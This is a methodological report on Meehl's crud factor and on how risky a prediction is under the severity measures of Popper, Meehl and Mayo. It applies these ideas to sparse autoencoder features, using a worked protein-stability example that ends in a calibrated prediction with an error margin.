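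Meehl (1990) returned to these data in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, now reporting 57,000 students and 990 pairs of variables, 92% of which were significantly related. For instance, 83% of Baptist students enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans. In another dataset, with about 25,000 men and 25,000 women, 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire distinguished the sexes, including "I sometimes tease animals" and "My hands and feet are usually warm enough". Meehl called this background of correlations the crud factor. He stressed that the correlations are "facts about the world", not flukes of sampling that a bigger sample would remove. Their causes are real and complicated, and mostly have no connection with the theory under test.

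In 2004 the psychologist Niels Waller tested the two-urn argument using personality questionnaires from more than 80,000 people. His simulations strongly supported Meehl's claim that, in large samples, a directional prediction succeeds about half the time even without a sensible theory behind it.

Few psychologists had samples of that size, so Meehl worked out a more typical case. He assumed an average background correlation of 0.30 and two groups of 37 people, a sample size he had found to be representative when he looked through journals. A study of this kind detects the background difference 64% of the time. A worthless theory with a randomly chosen direction is right about the direction half the time, so it succeeds in 32% of studies, although the researcher believes the chance of succeeding by luck is at most 5%.

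He thought even this was too low, because researchers do not choose directions at random. They know from common sense that good grades go with good test scores and that one symptom of mental illness goes with another, so they can guess the sign correctly more than half of the time and then credit the theory. The researchers in the protein laboratory already know about the hot-spring microbes, so they too could predict the sign of the correlation without any theory of what the feature represents.

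### One worthless theory at three sample sizes

Numbers make the contrast between the two kinds of prediction clearer. Suppose that the true correlations between pairs of variables in some field are spread around zero in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.1$, so that about two-thirds of them lie between −0.1 and 0.1. The theory is worthless, meaning that it has no bearing on which correlation the researchers happen to test. In a sample of *n* cases, the standard error of a correlation (the typical size of the sampling error) is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$. The observed correlation then varies around zero with standard deviation

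$$s = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

A directional prediction succeeds, at the one-sided 5% level, if the observed correlation is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. With Φ for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value, the probability of this is

$$P_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645}{\sqrt{1 + n\sigma^2}}\right)$$

As *n* grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the probability rises towards one half, as Meehl said it would.

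Now suppose that the theory predicts a correlation of 0.30, and that the researchers accept any result within 1.96 standard errors of it. A worthless theory passes with probability

$$P_{\text{point}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.30 + 1.96/\sqrt{n}}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.30 - 1.96/\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

The table adds a third kind of prediction, in which the researchers note the sign of the correlation in one sample and predict the same sign in a second sample of equal size.

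| Sample size | Direction chosen at random | Direction copied from an earlier sample | Correlation of 0.30 predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |

If the correlation really is 0.30, the point prediction passes about 95% of the time at every sample size. Only a worthless theory's chance of passing changes with sample size, and with a million cases it is about 1 in 5,700. The exact figure depends on the assumed spread, but even with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be only about 0.3%.

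With only 100 cases, however, the worthless theory is more likely to pass if it predicts a number than if it predicts only a direction, because the margin of error is so wide that any correlation from about 0.10 to 0.50 counts as a match. A predicted number is a hard test only if the measurement is precise enough to show when the number is wrong. With a million cases, a theory that predicts 0.30 when the truth is 0.31 would almost certainly fail, which is one reason to consider predicting a range.

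Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, gives a way to translate such figures into how much a researcher should believe afterwards. He divides the probability that a true hypothesis passes by the probability that a false one does, and calls the ratio Λ the test's leverage. If π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, then the share of successful ones that are true is

$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{\pi\Lambda}{\pi\Lambda + (1-\pi)}$$

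With textbook figures, a true hypothesis succeeds 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, which gives a leverage of 16. If one hypothesis in ten is true, 64% of the successful ones are true. In the million-case example, a true theory almost always gets its direction right and a worthless one does so 49% of the time, so the leverage is about 2 and only 18% of successful theories would be true. If the researchers copied the direction from an earlier sample, the leverage would be close to 1, and success would leave the figure near the original 10%. Pollanen shows that lasting, unmeasured confounding, in which some other cause affects both of the things being compared, can have this effect on observational studies in general, even without misconduct. His result applies to studies that report only whether an effect was significant, and he notes that measured effect sizes can contain more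 information.

### Thousands of features at once

Researchers who work with features are usually in the situation described in the table's third column. They have a large dataset and thousands of features, and they look for features that correlate with the outcome. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) turned this search into a general method called HypotheSAEs, which works on collections of texts where each text has an outcome, such as how many people clicked on a headline.

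The method converts each text into a list of numbers and trains a sparse autoencoder on those lists. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the autoencoder's features. A penalty forces most features' weights to zero, and the method adjusts it until a chosen number of features remain. A language model then writes a label for each remaining feature, and each label becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being surprised or shocked get more clicks".

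Movva and colleagues tested the hypotheses on texts they had set aside. A language model marked which texts fitted each label, and the researchers checked whether the marks predicted the outcome in a statistical model that included all 20 labels for a dataset. They divided the usual 5% threshold by 20 to allow for the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). Across headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress, 45 of 60 hypotheses were significant. The best of three rival methods produced 24.

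This is a fair way to compare methods, because the same background correlations affected every method. It also guards against the "Townsend" problem, in which a label fits only the data it came from. But the 45 successes are less impressive as tests of individual hypotheses, because a label counts as a success if its weight in the model differs reliably from zero, and no hypothesis specifies how large the weight should be. The 15 successful headline labels each had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a label ranks a randomly chosen winning headline above a losing one, with ties counting as half, so a coin toss would score 0.50. Together, the 20 headline labels reached 0.69, so they had some predictive power. However, Movva and colleagues reserved a large set of headlines for testing to detect weak effects, and with enough headlines almost any label would pass.

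Features can also appear to predict an outcome by chance. If 32,768 features have no relation to the outcome, about 1,640 will still test as significant at the 5% level. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with a statistical method called knockoffs. He used a small language model, Pythia-70M, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each marked as positive or negative. From an autoencoder with 32,768 features, he kept the 512 that were most active on average.

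For each of the 512, a program generates a knockoff, an artificial feature that has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but is made without looking at whether the reviews are positive. Then a model predicts the reviews' sentiment from all 1,024 real and artificial features together. Each real feature gets a score, the size of its own weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight:

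$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If a real feature adds nothing to the prediction, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of large negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many large positive scores are due to luck. The method chooses the lowest threshold *t* that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

where *q* is the false discovery rate, the share of selected features that the researcher is willing to have wrong on average. Enkhbayar set *q* to 0.1. The threshold came out at 0.158 and selected 129 features, so at most 11 features can have scored −0.158 or lower.

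The guarantee is somewhat weaker than Enkhbayar suggests. He writes that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% limit applies to the average over many repetitions of the procedure, and any one run could exceed it. He also concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious, but the method limits errors only among the features it selects. A feature that misses the threshold may have a real but weak link to sentiment. The knockoffs also assume that activations roughly follow a bell curve. That assumption fits poorly when a feature is usually zero, and one of his top three was zero on 95% of sentences.

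### Real correlations that mean little

Even a perfect version of this method would not remove the crud factor. In statistics, a false discovery is a feature selected despite having no true association with the outcome. If Meehl is right, few features have exactly zero association, so a researcher could select hundreds of irrelevant features without making a false discovery.

A stricter threshold helps little under the earlier assumptions, in which we measure 10,000 proteins and the true correlations between 32,768 features and melting temperature have a standard deviation of 0.1. A Bonferroni correction would divide the 5% threshold by 32,768, which would keep the chance of even one false positive to about one in twenty. About 63% of the features would still pass, because their correlations are real.

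It is easy to think of reasons why a protein feature would correlate with melting temperature. A feature that merely marks descent from heat-loving ancestors will do so, and features for protein length or a common amino acid might too.

The obvious remedy is to control for the other causes. Knockoffs already do some of this, because they test whether a feature adds anything once the other features are in the model. They should not select a feature that goes with positive reviews only because it tends to accompany another of the 512. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs in a similar direction by letting researchers name other variables to account for when selecting features. A protein laboratory could name the temperature at which each organism lives.

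Researchers can only control for what they have measured, and imperfect controls leave some of the spurious correlation in place. *Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (2025) simulated a large population with many yes-or-no traits that were all correlated but did not cause one another. A simulated investigator who recognised the problem used regression to control for one, two, four or eight of the other traits, but this did not reliably remove the small, spurious associations. An association that stabilises as more controls are added may be real, or the survey may not have measured the confounder that explains it.

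More data does not help with this either. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (2026) argues that as data improve, researchers become more likely to get a statistically convincing estimate of an effect whether or not the effect is causal. The paper still defends causal research with observational data, but argues that the case for a causal interpretation has to come from outside the statistics.

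### How large is the crud factor?

Meehl's argument matters less if the background correlations are very small, and nobody has a good general figure for them. Meehl admitted that he had no accurate information about their average size in any field. His examples were high, with the scales of one personality test typically correlating at 0.35 to 0.40 with each other. But scales from one questionnaire share items and are affected by the same answering habits, so they probably overstate the background. In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, 198 correlations between different laboratory tasks had a median of 0.13. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found that the middle 95% of the non-significant correlations in its sample of papers lay between 0 and 0.21, ignoring sign, though some of that spread is sampling error.

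Orben and Lakens (2020), in *Crud (Re)Defined*, question whether anyone can prove the crud factor exists or estimate it. They find that psychologists widely misunderstand the idea and use it to dismiss small effects they would rather not have found. For example, the paper on cognitive control tasks describes the crud factor as the idea that correlations below 0.20 are "nothing but noise". Meehl meant almost the opposite, that these correlations are real and would appear again in a new sample. Orben and Lakens want the concept taken more seriously, and think a crud factor should be a large inconvenience to psychology as a whole.

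A laboratory with an autoencoder can do better than guess. It has thousands of features and can compute the correlation of every one of them with melting temperature. After allowing for sampling error, the spread of those correlations is an estimate of the crud factor for exactly the question at hand. A web page titled *The Crud Factor* gives a test for this situation. It replaces the null hypothesis of zero with the hypothesis that the correlation *r* is a typical draw from the background:

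$$z = \frac{|\operatorname{atanh}(r)|}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1/(n-3)}}$$

(The function atanh stretches the scale slightly so that sampling errors follow a bell curve.) Suppose the background has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the "heat stability" feature correlates with melting temperature at 0.12 in 10,000 proteins. In the usual test, this is about 12 standard errors from zero. Against the background, *z* is only 1.2, and about 23% of arbitrary features would show a correlation at least as strong in either direction. Adding more proteins would barely change this, because by the page's rule of thumb, the background matters more than sampling error once *n* passes about $1/\sigma^2 + 3$, which here is 103 proteins.

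This kind of test is unreliable when effects are small. If a genuine causal effect produces a correlation of about 0.1, equal to the background's standard deviation, even the best rule for telling the effect from the background by the correlation alone is wrong about 31% of the time. For an effect of 0.3, it is wrong about 7% of the time.

### Experiments and the even chance

Randomised experiments avoid most of the problem, because groups that are assigned randomly don't differ systematically in religion, class or anything else beforehand. In 1967 Meehl granted that his argument was less convincing for experiments, though he thought it still held. For example, he was confident that people who had gone ten hours without food would name colours at a different speed from people who had just eaten, even though hunger has no interesting connection with naming colours, because hunger affects alertness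 and alertness affects almost everything. By 1990 he exempted pure experiments from his argument, but noted that Lykken and several students thought he was being too cautious.

The headline data come from an experiment in which the website randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks were due to the headlines. But editors chose the words, and a headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter, vaguer or more personal than its rival. The experiment therefore shows that one headline gets more clicks than another, but not whether surprise is the reason.

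The protein laboratory could run an experiment by copying the pattern behind its feature into randomly chosen proteins and making unrelated changes of the same size to the others. Shared ancestry could then no longer explain a difference between the groups. Meehl's worry about hunger still has a counterpart here, since almost any change to a protein will shift its melting temperature a little. But most changes to a natural protein make it less stable, so even a directional prediction would be risky in this experiment. If the pattern had nothing to do with heat, a prediction that the altered proteins will melt at higher temperatures than the originals would usually fail.

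## How can the riskiness of a prediction be measured?

Suppose the protein laboratory predicts that copying the pattern behind its "heat stability" feature into a natural protein will raise the protein's melting temperature by 3 to 5 degrees. (How a feature could yield such a range is a separate problem.) The researchers also know roughly how changes of the same size affect the melting temperature when made without the feature's help. In this invented example, those changes shift it by −2 degrees on average, and the shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 degrees.

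"It rises by 3 to 5 degrees" is a riskier prediction than "it rises", but how much riskier depends on what we mean by risk. Popper, Meehl and the philosopher Deborah Mayo each proposed a way to quantify the strength of a test, and their measures can give very different results for the same experiment.

### Popper's severity

Meehl liked to explain risk with weather forecasts. If his theory of climate predicts rain sometime next April, and it rains, nobody will be impressed. If the theory predicts rain on 7 of the 30 days and it rains on exactly 7, people may take some notice, but they could still attribute it to luck. They will be seriously interested if the theory names the 7 days correctly, and more so if it also gives the inches of rain for each.

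We can attach rough probabilities to predictions. Suppose that each day in April independently has a 7 in 30 chance of rain. Some rain during the month is then almost certain, exactly seven wet days has a probability of about 17%, and a correct list of all the wet days has a probability of about 1 in 12 million. If there were nothing to the theory, getting the list right would be what Meehl called a "damn strange coincidence". He argued in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory earns credit mainly by predicting facts that would be improbable without it, a principle he named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon.

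Precision is one way to make a prediction improbable, but a vague prediction can be improbable too. "Some rain in April" would be a bold prediction in a desert. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) discuss a similar argument by Vanpaemel that a severe test has to rule out plausible outcomes. A forecast that rules out only snow in the Sahara carries little risk, even if it rules out many kinds of snow, because all of them are unlikely there.

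Popper had already put this idea into a formula. Let *h* be the hypothesis, *e* the outcome, and *b* the background knowledge, meaning everything the researchers accept as unproblematic while they run the test. The severity of the test is

$$S'(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e \mid h, b)}{p(e \mid b)}$$

which is the probability of the outcome given the hypothesis, divided by its probability on background knowledge alone. Popper also gave a version that cannot go below −1 or above 1:

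$$S(e,h,b) = \frac{p(e \mid h, b) - p(e \mid b)}{p(e \mid h, b) + p(e \mid b)}$$

He saw little to choose between them, because they rank tests in the same order.

In the protein example, the background is the effect of ordinary changes, which raise the melting temperature 25% of the time and raise it by 3 to 5 degrees about 4% of the time. If the hypothesis guarantees the predicted outcome, the top of the fraction is 1, so a success favours the hypothesis by about 4 to 1 for "it rises" and about 25 to 1 for "3 to 5". Suppose that one in ten such hypotheses is true. By the formula Pollanen uses, about 31% of the hypotheses that pass the directional test would be true, compared with roughly three-quarters of those that pass the interval test.

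No real hypothesis guarantees its outcome, because measurements contain errors. If the true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 5 degrees and the standard error is 0.25 degrees, the measured value will land outside that range about 10% of the time even if the hypothesis is true. This lowers the ratio only slightly, to about 23 to 1, but a standard error of 2 degrees lowers it to less than 7 to 1. Better instruments therefore make a successful interval prediction more impressive, the opposite of what Meehl found for directional predictions in psychology.

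The outcome *e* also has to describe everything the researchers did. Suppose they alter the protein in 20 different ways and report only the version that rose by 4 degrees. The outcome is then that at least one of 20 changes produced a rise of 3 to 5 degrees, which would happen 54% of the time with ordinary changes. The ratio is then less than 2 to 1.

### Meehl's index and the near miss

Suppose the melting temperature rises by 0.4 degrees. The interval prediction has failed by Popper's measure, as it would have if the temperature had dropped by 9 degrees. Meehl thought this measure was too crude. He believed that nearly all theories in psychology are false taken literally, though some are much closer to the truth than others. He compared them to a newspaper report of a car accident, which we wouldn't call false just because the reporter got a driver's middle name wrong.

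His 1990 index therefore replaces "Did I pass?" with "How close did I come?". It requires a background range, which Meehl called the *Spielraum*: the values that researchers judge possible before they consider the hypothesis. The index is

$$C = \left(1 - \frac{\text{deviation}}{\text{background range}}\right)\left(1 - \frac{\text{tolerance}}{\text{background range}}\right)$$

The tolerance is the width of the predicted range. The deviation is the distance from the result to the nearest edge of that range, or zero if the result falls inside it. Nalborczyk's *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* illustrates the calculation with a prediction that somebody's IQ lies between 111 and 114. If plausible IQs run from 55 to 145, the prediction has a tolerance of 3 points out of 90, and scores 0.97 if it is correct. A correct prediction of an exact value scores 1. Meehl described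 a theory's track record by averaging the index over all the studies that had tested it.

Now take the protein, with a background range from −10 to +10 degrees. "It rises" tolerates half of the range, so it scores 0.5 if it succeeds. "3 to 5" tolerates a tenth of the range and scores 0.9. If the observed rise is 0.4 degrees, "it rises" has succeeded and still scores 0.5. "3 to 5" has missed by 2.6 degrees, and its score is

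$$\left(1 - \frac{2.6}{20}\right)\left(1 - \frac{2}{20}\right) = 0.87 \times 0.9 = 0.78$$

So the prediction that failed scores higher than the one that succeeded, which is the kind of result Meehl intended. He thought that if a correlation turns out to be 0.4, a theory that predicted a value between 0.1 and 0.3 deserves more attention than one that predicted only a positive correlation. The index can be read as a numerical version of the "good-enough principle" that Serlin and Lapsley had proposed in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, in reply to Meehl's earlier papers.

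This is partly right, but the 0.78 is misleading because the index rewards a narrow range so heavily that being wrong barely lowers the score. If the altered protein had melted 2 degrees lower, as we would expect from an ordinary change, "3 to 5" would have missed by 5 degrees and still scored 0.68, well above a correct prediction of "it rises". Someone who predicted "3 to 5" for ordinary changes would score 0.67 on average, and would beat the best possible score for "it rises" about 90% of the time.

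A fairer comparison is based on how often an ordinary change would do as well. The prediction "it rises" succeeds for 25% of ordinary changes, and about 21% of ordinary changes come within 2.6 degrees of the predicted range, as the 0.4 result did. By this standard, the near miss is about as unimpressive as the vague prediction's success.

It also matters whether the result falls above or below the predicted range. A rise of 7.6 degrees is 2.6 above the range, so it too scores 0.78. But fewer than one in a thousand ordinary changes raise the melting temperature by 7.6 degrees or more, while 21% raise it by 0.4 or more. Researchers who see a rise of 7.6 have probably found something out of the ordinary, even though they predicted the wrong number, whereas a rise of 0.4 may come from an ordinary change that happened to do slightly better than usual.

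A near miss should therefore count for more than a vague success only if the result is far from what would have happened anyway. The correlation of 0.4 meets this condition in a field where most correlations lie between −0.2 and 0.2. Salmon's principle implies the same condition, since Meehl counted near misses in a theory's favour when they too would be strange coincidences without the theory. The index departs from the principle because it treats every value in the background range alike, though some are much more common. Meehl regarded the index as rough and tentative.

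### Mayo's severity

Mayo also uses the word "severity", but she calculates it from the data to find which claims the experiment has tested well. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) sets two conditions for a claim to pass a severe test. The data must agree with the claim, and the test must have been very likely to produce data that agreed less well if the claim were false. In the paper's example, a student's very high score on a hard exam is good evidence that she has mastered most of the material, because students who haven't mastered it would hardly ever score so high.

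Severity in this sense depends on the test, the result and the claim together, so one result can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. For the claim that a quantity μ is greater than some value μ₁, *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* gives the formula in a general form. For a measurement *x* whose errors follow a bell curve with standard error SE, it becomes

$$\mathrm{SEV}(\mu > \mu_1) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{x - \mu_1}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)$$

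where Φ is the same bell-curve share as before. We imagine that the true value is exactly μ₁, the borderline case in which the claim is just barely false, and work out how often we would then measure something lower than we did.

Van Dongen and colleagues explain severity with Mayo's example of an accident at a water plant. The plant should discharge water at about 150 degrees Fahrenheit, and 153 would be an emergency for the local ecosystem. A hundred measurements average 152, with a standard error of 1. The claim that the water is hotter than 150 has a severity of 0.98, but the claim that it is hotter than 153 has a severity of only 0.16. The engineers have good evidence that the cooling system is failing, but not that there is an emergency.

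Suppose the protein laboratory measures a rise of 4.1 degrees with a standard error of 0.25. The claim that the true rise is more than 3.5 degrees has a severity of 0.99, but the claim that it is more than 4 degrees has a severity of only 0.66. If the true rise were exactly 4 degrees, about a third of measurements would still come out above 4.1, so the experiment does little to rule out that value. Severity measures what Mayo and Spanos call "how well probed" a claim is, not how probable it is, so 0.66 doesn't mean there is a 66% chance that the rise is more than 4 degrees.

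If the measured rise is 0.4 degrees, the claim "more than 3" has a severity of practically zero, so the prediction gets no credit for being a near miss. The researchers still learn something about the size of the effect, because "more than 0" has a severity of 0.95 and "less than 1" has a severity of 0.99.

Assessing severity helps with the very large datasets that worried Meehl. With a million cases, a correlation of 0.005 is five standard errors from zero, and a careless researcher might present it as an important finding. The claim that the correlation is greater than zero has a severity close to 1, but the claim that it is greater than 0.01 has almost none. The method does not address the crud factor, though.

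Mayo also disagrees with Meehl about failures. Meehl worried that researchers who celebrate a successful prediction but keep the theory after a failed one are playing "heads I win, tails you lose". Mayo's blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?* defends them when the test had little chance of detecting the effect. Suppose the laboratory had a poor instrument with a standard error of 3 degrees. A measured rise of 8 degrees would still be good evidence of some rise, with a severity above 0.99, but a measured rise of 1 degree would be weak evidence that the true rise is below 3 degrees, with a severity of only 0.75.

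Van Dongen and colleagues correctly object that Mayo's severity doesn't depend on how specific the prediction was. The claim "more than 3.5 degrees" has a severity of 0.99 whether the researchers predicted 3 to 5 degrees, 0 to 20 degrees, or nothing. Severity is useful for measuring how well an experiment supports a claim about size, but it doesn't measure how risky the prediction was.

### What the researcher has to supply

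The three methods score the two predictions as follows, with a standard error of 0.25 degrees for Mayo's severity and, for simplicity, no measurement error in Popper's ratio:

| Prediction | Observed rise | Popper's ratio | Meehl's index | Mayo's severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It rises | 4.1 | 4 | 0.50 | above 0.99 |
| It rises by 3 to 5 | 4.1 | 25 | 0.90 | above 0.99 |
| It rises | 0.4 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
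| It rises by 3 to 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.78 | below 0.01 |

Popper's ratio requires researchers to state how probable each outcome is with and without the hypothesis. This is hard in a new field, where nobody may know what ordinary changes do. Mayo's severity requires the standard error and an honest account of how the researchers got the result. Meehl's index requires only the two ends of the background range, so it is the easiest to calculate and also the easiest to manipulate.

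Nalborczyk lists several places where those ends can come from: the definition of a scale, physical limits, or background knowledge. These can give very different answers. A biologist who knows how much single changes usually do might choose −5 to +5 degrees. Somebody else could point out that natural proteins melt at anything from near freezing to above boiling, and defend −40 to +40. The choice has a large effect on the scores for "3 to 5":

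| Background range | Success | 0.4 observed | −2 observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to +5 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| −10 to +10 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| −40 to +40 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

With the widest range, the prediction scores 0.91 even when the protein behaves just like any other altered protein. A successful prediction of "it rises" scores 0.5 with all three ranges because they are symmetrical around zero. Researchers can raise that score too by choosing a lopsided range. If they choose −20 to +5, "it rises" covers only a fifth of the range, so a success scores 0.8.

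Popper's ratio has the same weakness in a milder form. If the researchers assume that ordinary changes lower the melting temperature by 5 degrees on average instead of 2, the ratio for "3 to 5" rises from about 25 to almost 300. They could also inflate the ratio by counting only random changes as ordinary. Protein engineers already know some ways to make proteins more stable, such as replacing an unusual amino acid with the one most common in related proteins. If these changes raise the melting temperature by 1 degree on average, with the same spread, about 16% of them will raise it by 3 to 5 degrees, and the ratio is only about 6. They are the better comparison for a laboratory that wants to show its feature is useful, because its competitors would not make changes at random.

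The best protection is to measure the background, meaning how far the melting temperature shifts when changes are chosen without using the feature. The laboratory could make a few dozen such changes in the same protein and record the shift from each. If that is too expensive, the researchers could take the spread of shifts from published measurements and settle on it before they see their own results.

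Researchers who report Mayo's severity may be tempted to leave out part of the procedure. Suppose the laboratory measures the rise five times, each time with a standard error of 0.25, and reports only the highest value, 4.1. If 4.1 were the only measurement, the severity would be 0.99 for "more than 3.5" and 0.66 for "more than 4". Accounting for all five measurements lowers these to 0.96 and 0.12. A reader who doesn't know about the other four measurements can't make this correction. Rubin (2025) points out that unplanned departures from a study's design raise its error rate, and so lower its severity in Mayo's sense, by an unknown amount. He concludes that preregistration, the practice of publishing a plan in advance, does not make severity easier to evaluate if researchers may then deviate from the plan.

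### A rival that predicts otherwise

A prediction can do well on all of these measures without testing the researchers' hypothesis. The laboratory believes that the pattern behind its feature makes proteins withstand heat. Suppose a colleague thinks that the feature only marks descent from heat-loving microbes, and that copying almost any stretch of sequence from a heat-loving relative would raise the melting temperature by 3 to 5 degrees. The laboratory then observes a rise of 4.1 degrees. This result favors the laboratory's hypothesis by 25 to 1 when the alternative is ordinary changes, but only by 1 to 1 when the alternative is the colleague's hypothesis, because both hypotheses predicted the same thing. Narrowing the prediction to between 4.0 and 4.2 degrees would not help if the colleague's hypothesis implied the same narrower range.

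Van Dongen and colleagues argue that we can't say how hard a test is without knowing the alternative. They imagine testing the claim that 90% of swans are white. A single white swan is enough to decide if the alternative is that all swans are black, but it is very little evidence if the alternative is that fewer than 80% are white. We would need to look at about 130 swans to distinguish 90% from 80% with a 5% chance of error either way.

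They fault Mayo's account for lacking an explicit alternative, but her general definition can handle the protein case. If the feature only marks ancestry, the experiment's result would have fit the laboratory's hypothesis just as well, so the hypothesis has not passed a severe test. The 0.99 applies to a different claim, that the melting temperature rose by more than 3.5 degrees for whatever reason. Mayo and Spanos themselves say that researchers commonly go wrong when they move from a statistical result to a substantive theory. But a researcher who has overlooked the rival explanation will not discover it from the calculation.

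Van Dongen and colleagues propose an alternative measure that takes the rival hypothesis into account. They use the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another, and measure a test by how far from 1 this factor is likely to be, in either direction. Researchers can calculate this before the experiment. Suppose a true hypothesis passes 90% of the time, we record only whether it passed, and we give even odds that the change is an ordinary one. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the expected factor is about 15 for the prediction "3 to 5" and about 5 for "it rises". If the only other possibility is the colleague's ancestry hypothesis, the factor is 1 for both predictions, so the experiment is not worth running.

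The laboratory needs an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. It could copy another stretch of similar length from the same heat-loving relative, choosing one that does not activate the feature. If the feature marks what makes proteins stable, this should behave like an ordinary change and probably lower the melting temperature. If the colleague's ancestry account is right, the melting temperature should rise about as much as before. The researchers could learn a good deal from the direction alone, because a drop would count heavily against the ancestry account even if they could not predict its size.

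## How does an activation become a number with units and a margin of error?

This report has not yet explained where the protein laboratory's prediction of 3 to 5 degrees comes from. The laboratory's network outputs amino-acid letters and has never processed a temperature, and a feature's activation has no units. The size of an activation depends on the scale of the numbers inside the network and on how the researchers trained the autoencoder, so a different autoencoder could give values ten times as large for the same proteins. The researchers have to compare activations with measured melting temperatures to predict in degrees, and the margin of error depends on how far off those predictions tend to be.

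The procedure has eight steps:

1. Fix the feature and its label.
2. Name the quantity to measure and the population of proteins.
3. Say whether the claim is about correlation or cause.
4. Calibrate activation against the quantity, on data that played no part in choosing the feature.
5. Calculate the value for a new case.
6. Add up the sources of error.
7. Name the best rival explanation and the value it predicts.
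8. State which result will count as failure.

### Deciding what the number is about

Fixing the feature means saving the exact autoencoder and the scoring rule, because a retrained autoencoder may not contain it. The features a biologist would most want are especially likely to be lost. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, only 15% of the features that best matched functional annotations, such as binding sites, reappeared in both of the other training runs, compared with 56% of the features that track one type of amino acid.

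The same project shows how to fix a label. A language model described each feature in a sentence, such as "fires on zinc-coordination residues". The researchers split these descriptions into claims about the type of amino acid and claims about its surroundings, and they chose the matching database categories by hand before calculating anything. All 17 claims about amino acids held, which is unsurprising because the language model had seen the amino acids when it wrote the descriptions. The claims about surroundings had a real chance of failing, because the researchers compared each feature's amino acids only with others of the same type. Of the 16 they could test, 11 held. Some of the other five may have failed for lack of data.

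The laboratory chooses the change in melting temperature of one named enzyme as the quantity to predict. *Supervised Learning of Protein Melting Temperature* notes that researchers generally consider changes in stability easier to predict than absolute stability.

The population matters at least as much. *TemBERTure* describes a program that predicts proteins' melting temperatures from their sequences. Its predictions correlate with the measured values at 0.78 overall, but at −0.33 among proteins from heat-loving organisms and 0.41 among the rest. The program had mostly learned to tell the two groups apart. A laboratory that calibrated a feature on such a mixture could get a slope that looks good overall but is useless within either group.

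Mixing species is a particular problem. *ProTstab2 for Prediction of Protein Thermal Stabilities* collected 34,913 proteins with melting temperatures from 27.6 to 98.9 °C, and the typical melting temperature in each organism followed the temperature at which it grows best. A feature that only detects whether a protein comes from a hot-spring organism could therefore have a steep slope across species, even if it didn't predict differences in melting temperature between proteins from the same species.

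The data needed to calibrate a claim depend on whether it is about correlation or cause. A line fitted to natural proteins can support a prediction about another natural protein, but predicting the effect of altering a protein requires measurements of altered proteins. Some of these measurements already exist. For *Predicting protein thermal stability changes upon point mutations using statistical potentials*, Pucci, Bourgeas and Rooman (2016) fitted their program to more than 1,600 mutations with measured changes in melting temperature.

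### From activation to degrees

Our laboratory's claim is causal, so it makes about 15 variants of its enzyme by copying in weaker and stronger versions of the pattern that activates the feature. For each variant, it records the rise in activation, *x*, and the change in melting temperature, Δ*T*, and fits a straight line:

$$\Delta T = b\,x, \qquad b = 1.6 \pm 0.08 \text{ degrees per unit of activation}$$

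The 0.08 is the standard error of the slope. The line passes through zero because an unaltered enzyme has no change in either quantity. If weak versions of the pattern made the enzyme less stable, the line would need a constant term with its own error. The line also applies only to variants made in this way. Ordinary changes that don't affect the feature lower the melting temperature by 2 degrees on average, but the line would predict no change for them.

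Now the researchers design a new variant and run its sequence through the network. Its activation is 2.5 units higher than the original's, so they predict a rise of 1.6 × 2.5 = 4.0 degrees. Three things could make the measured value differ from 4.0 even if the calibration is sound:

- The slope is uncertain by 0.08 per unit, which comes to 0.2 degrees over 2.5 units. This error grows with the distance from zero.
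- Variants with the same activation do not all shift by the same amount. Their scatter around the line has a standard deviation of 0.4 degrees.
- The assay, the laboratory's procedure for measuring melting temperature, has an error of 0.25 degrees for a difference between two proteins.

If these errors are independent, their squares add:

$$\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.4^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.51$$

About 95% of measurements should fall within 1.96 times the combined error, or 1.0 degree, of the prediction. This gives the range from 3.0 to 5.0 degrees.

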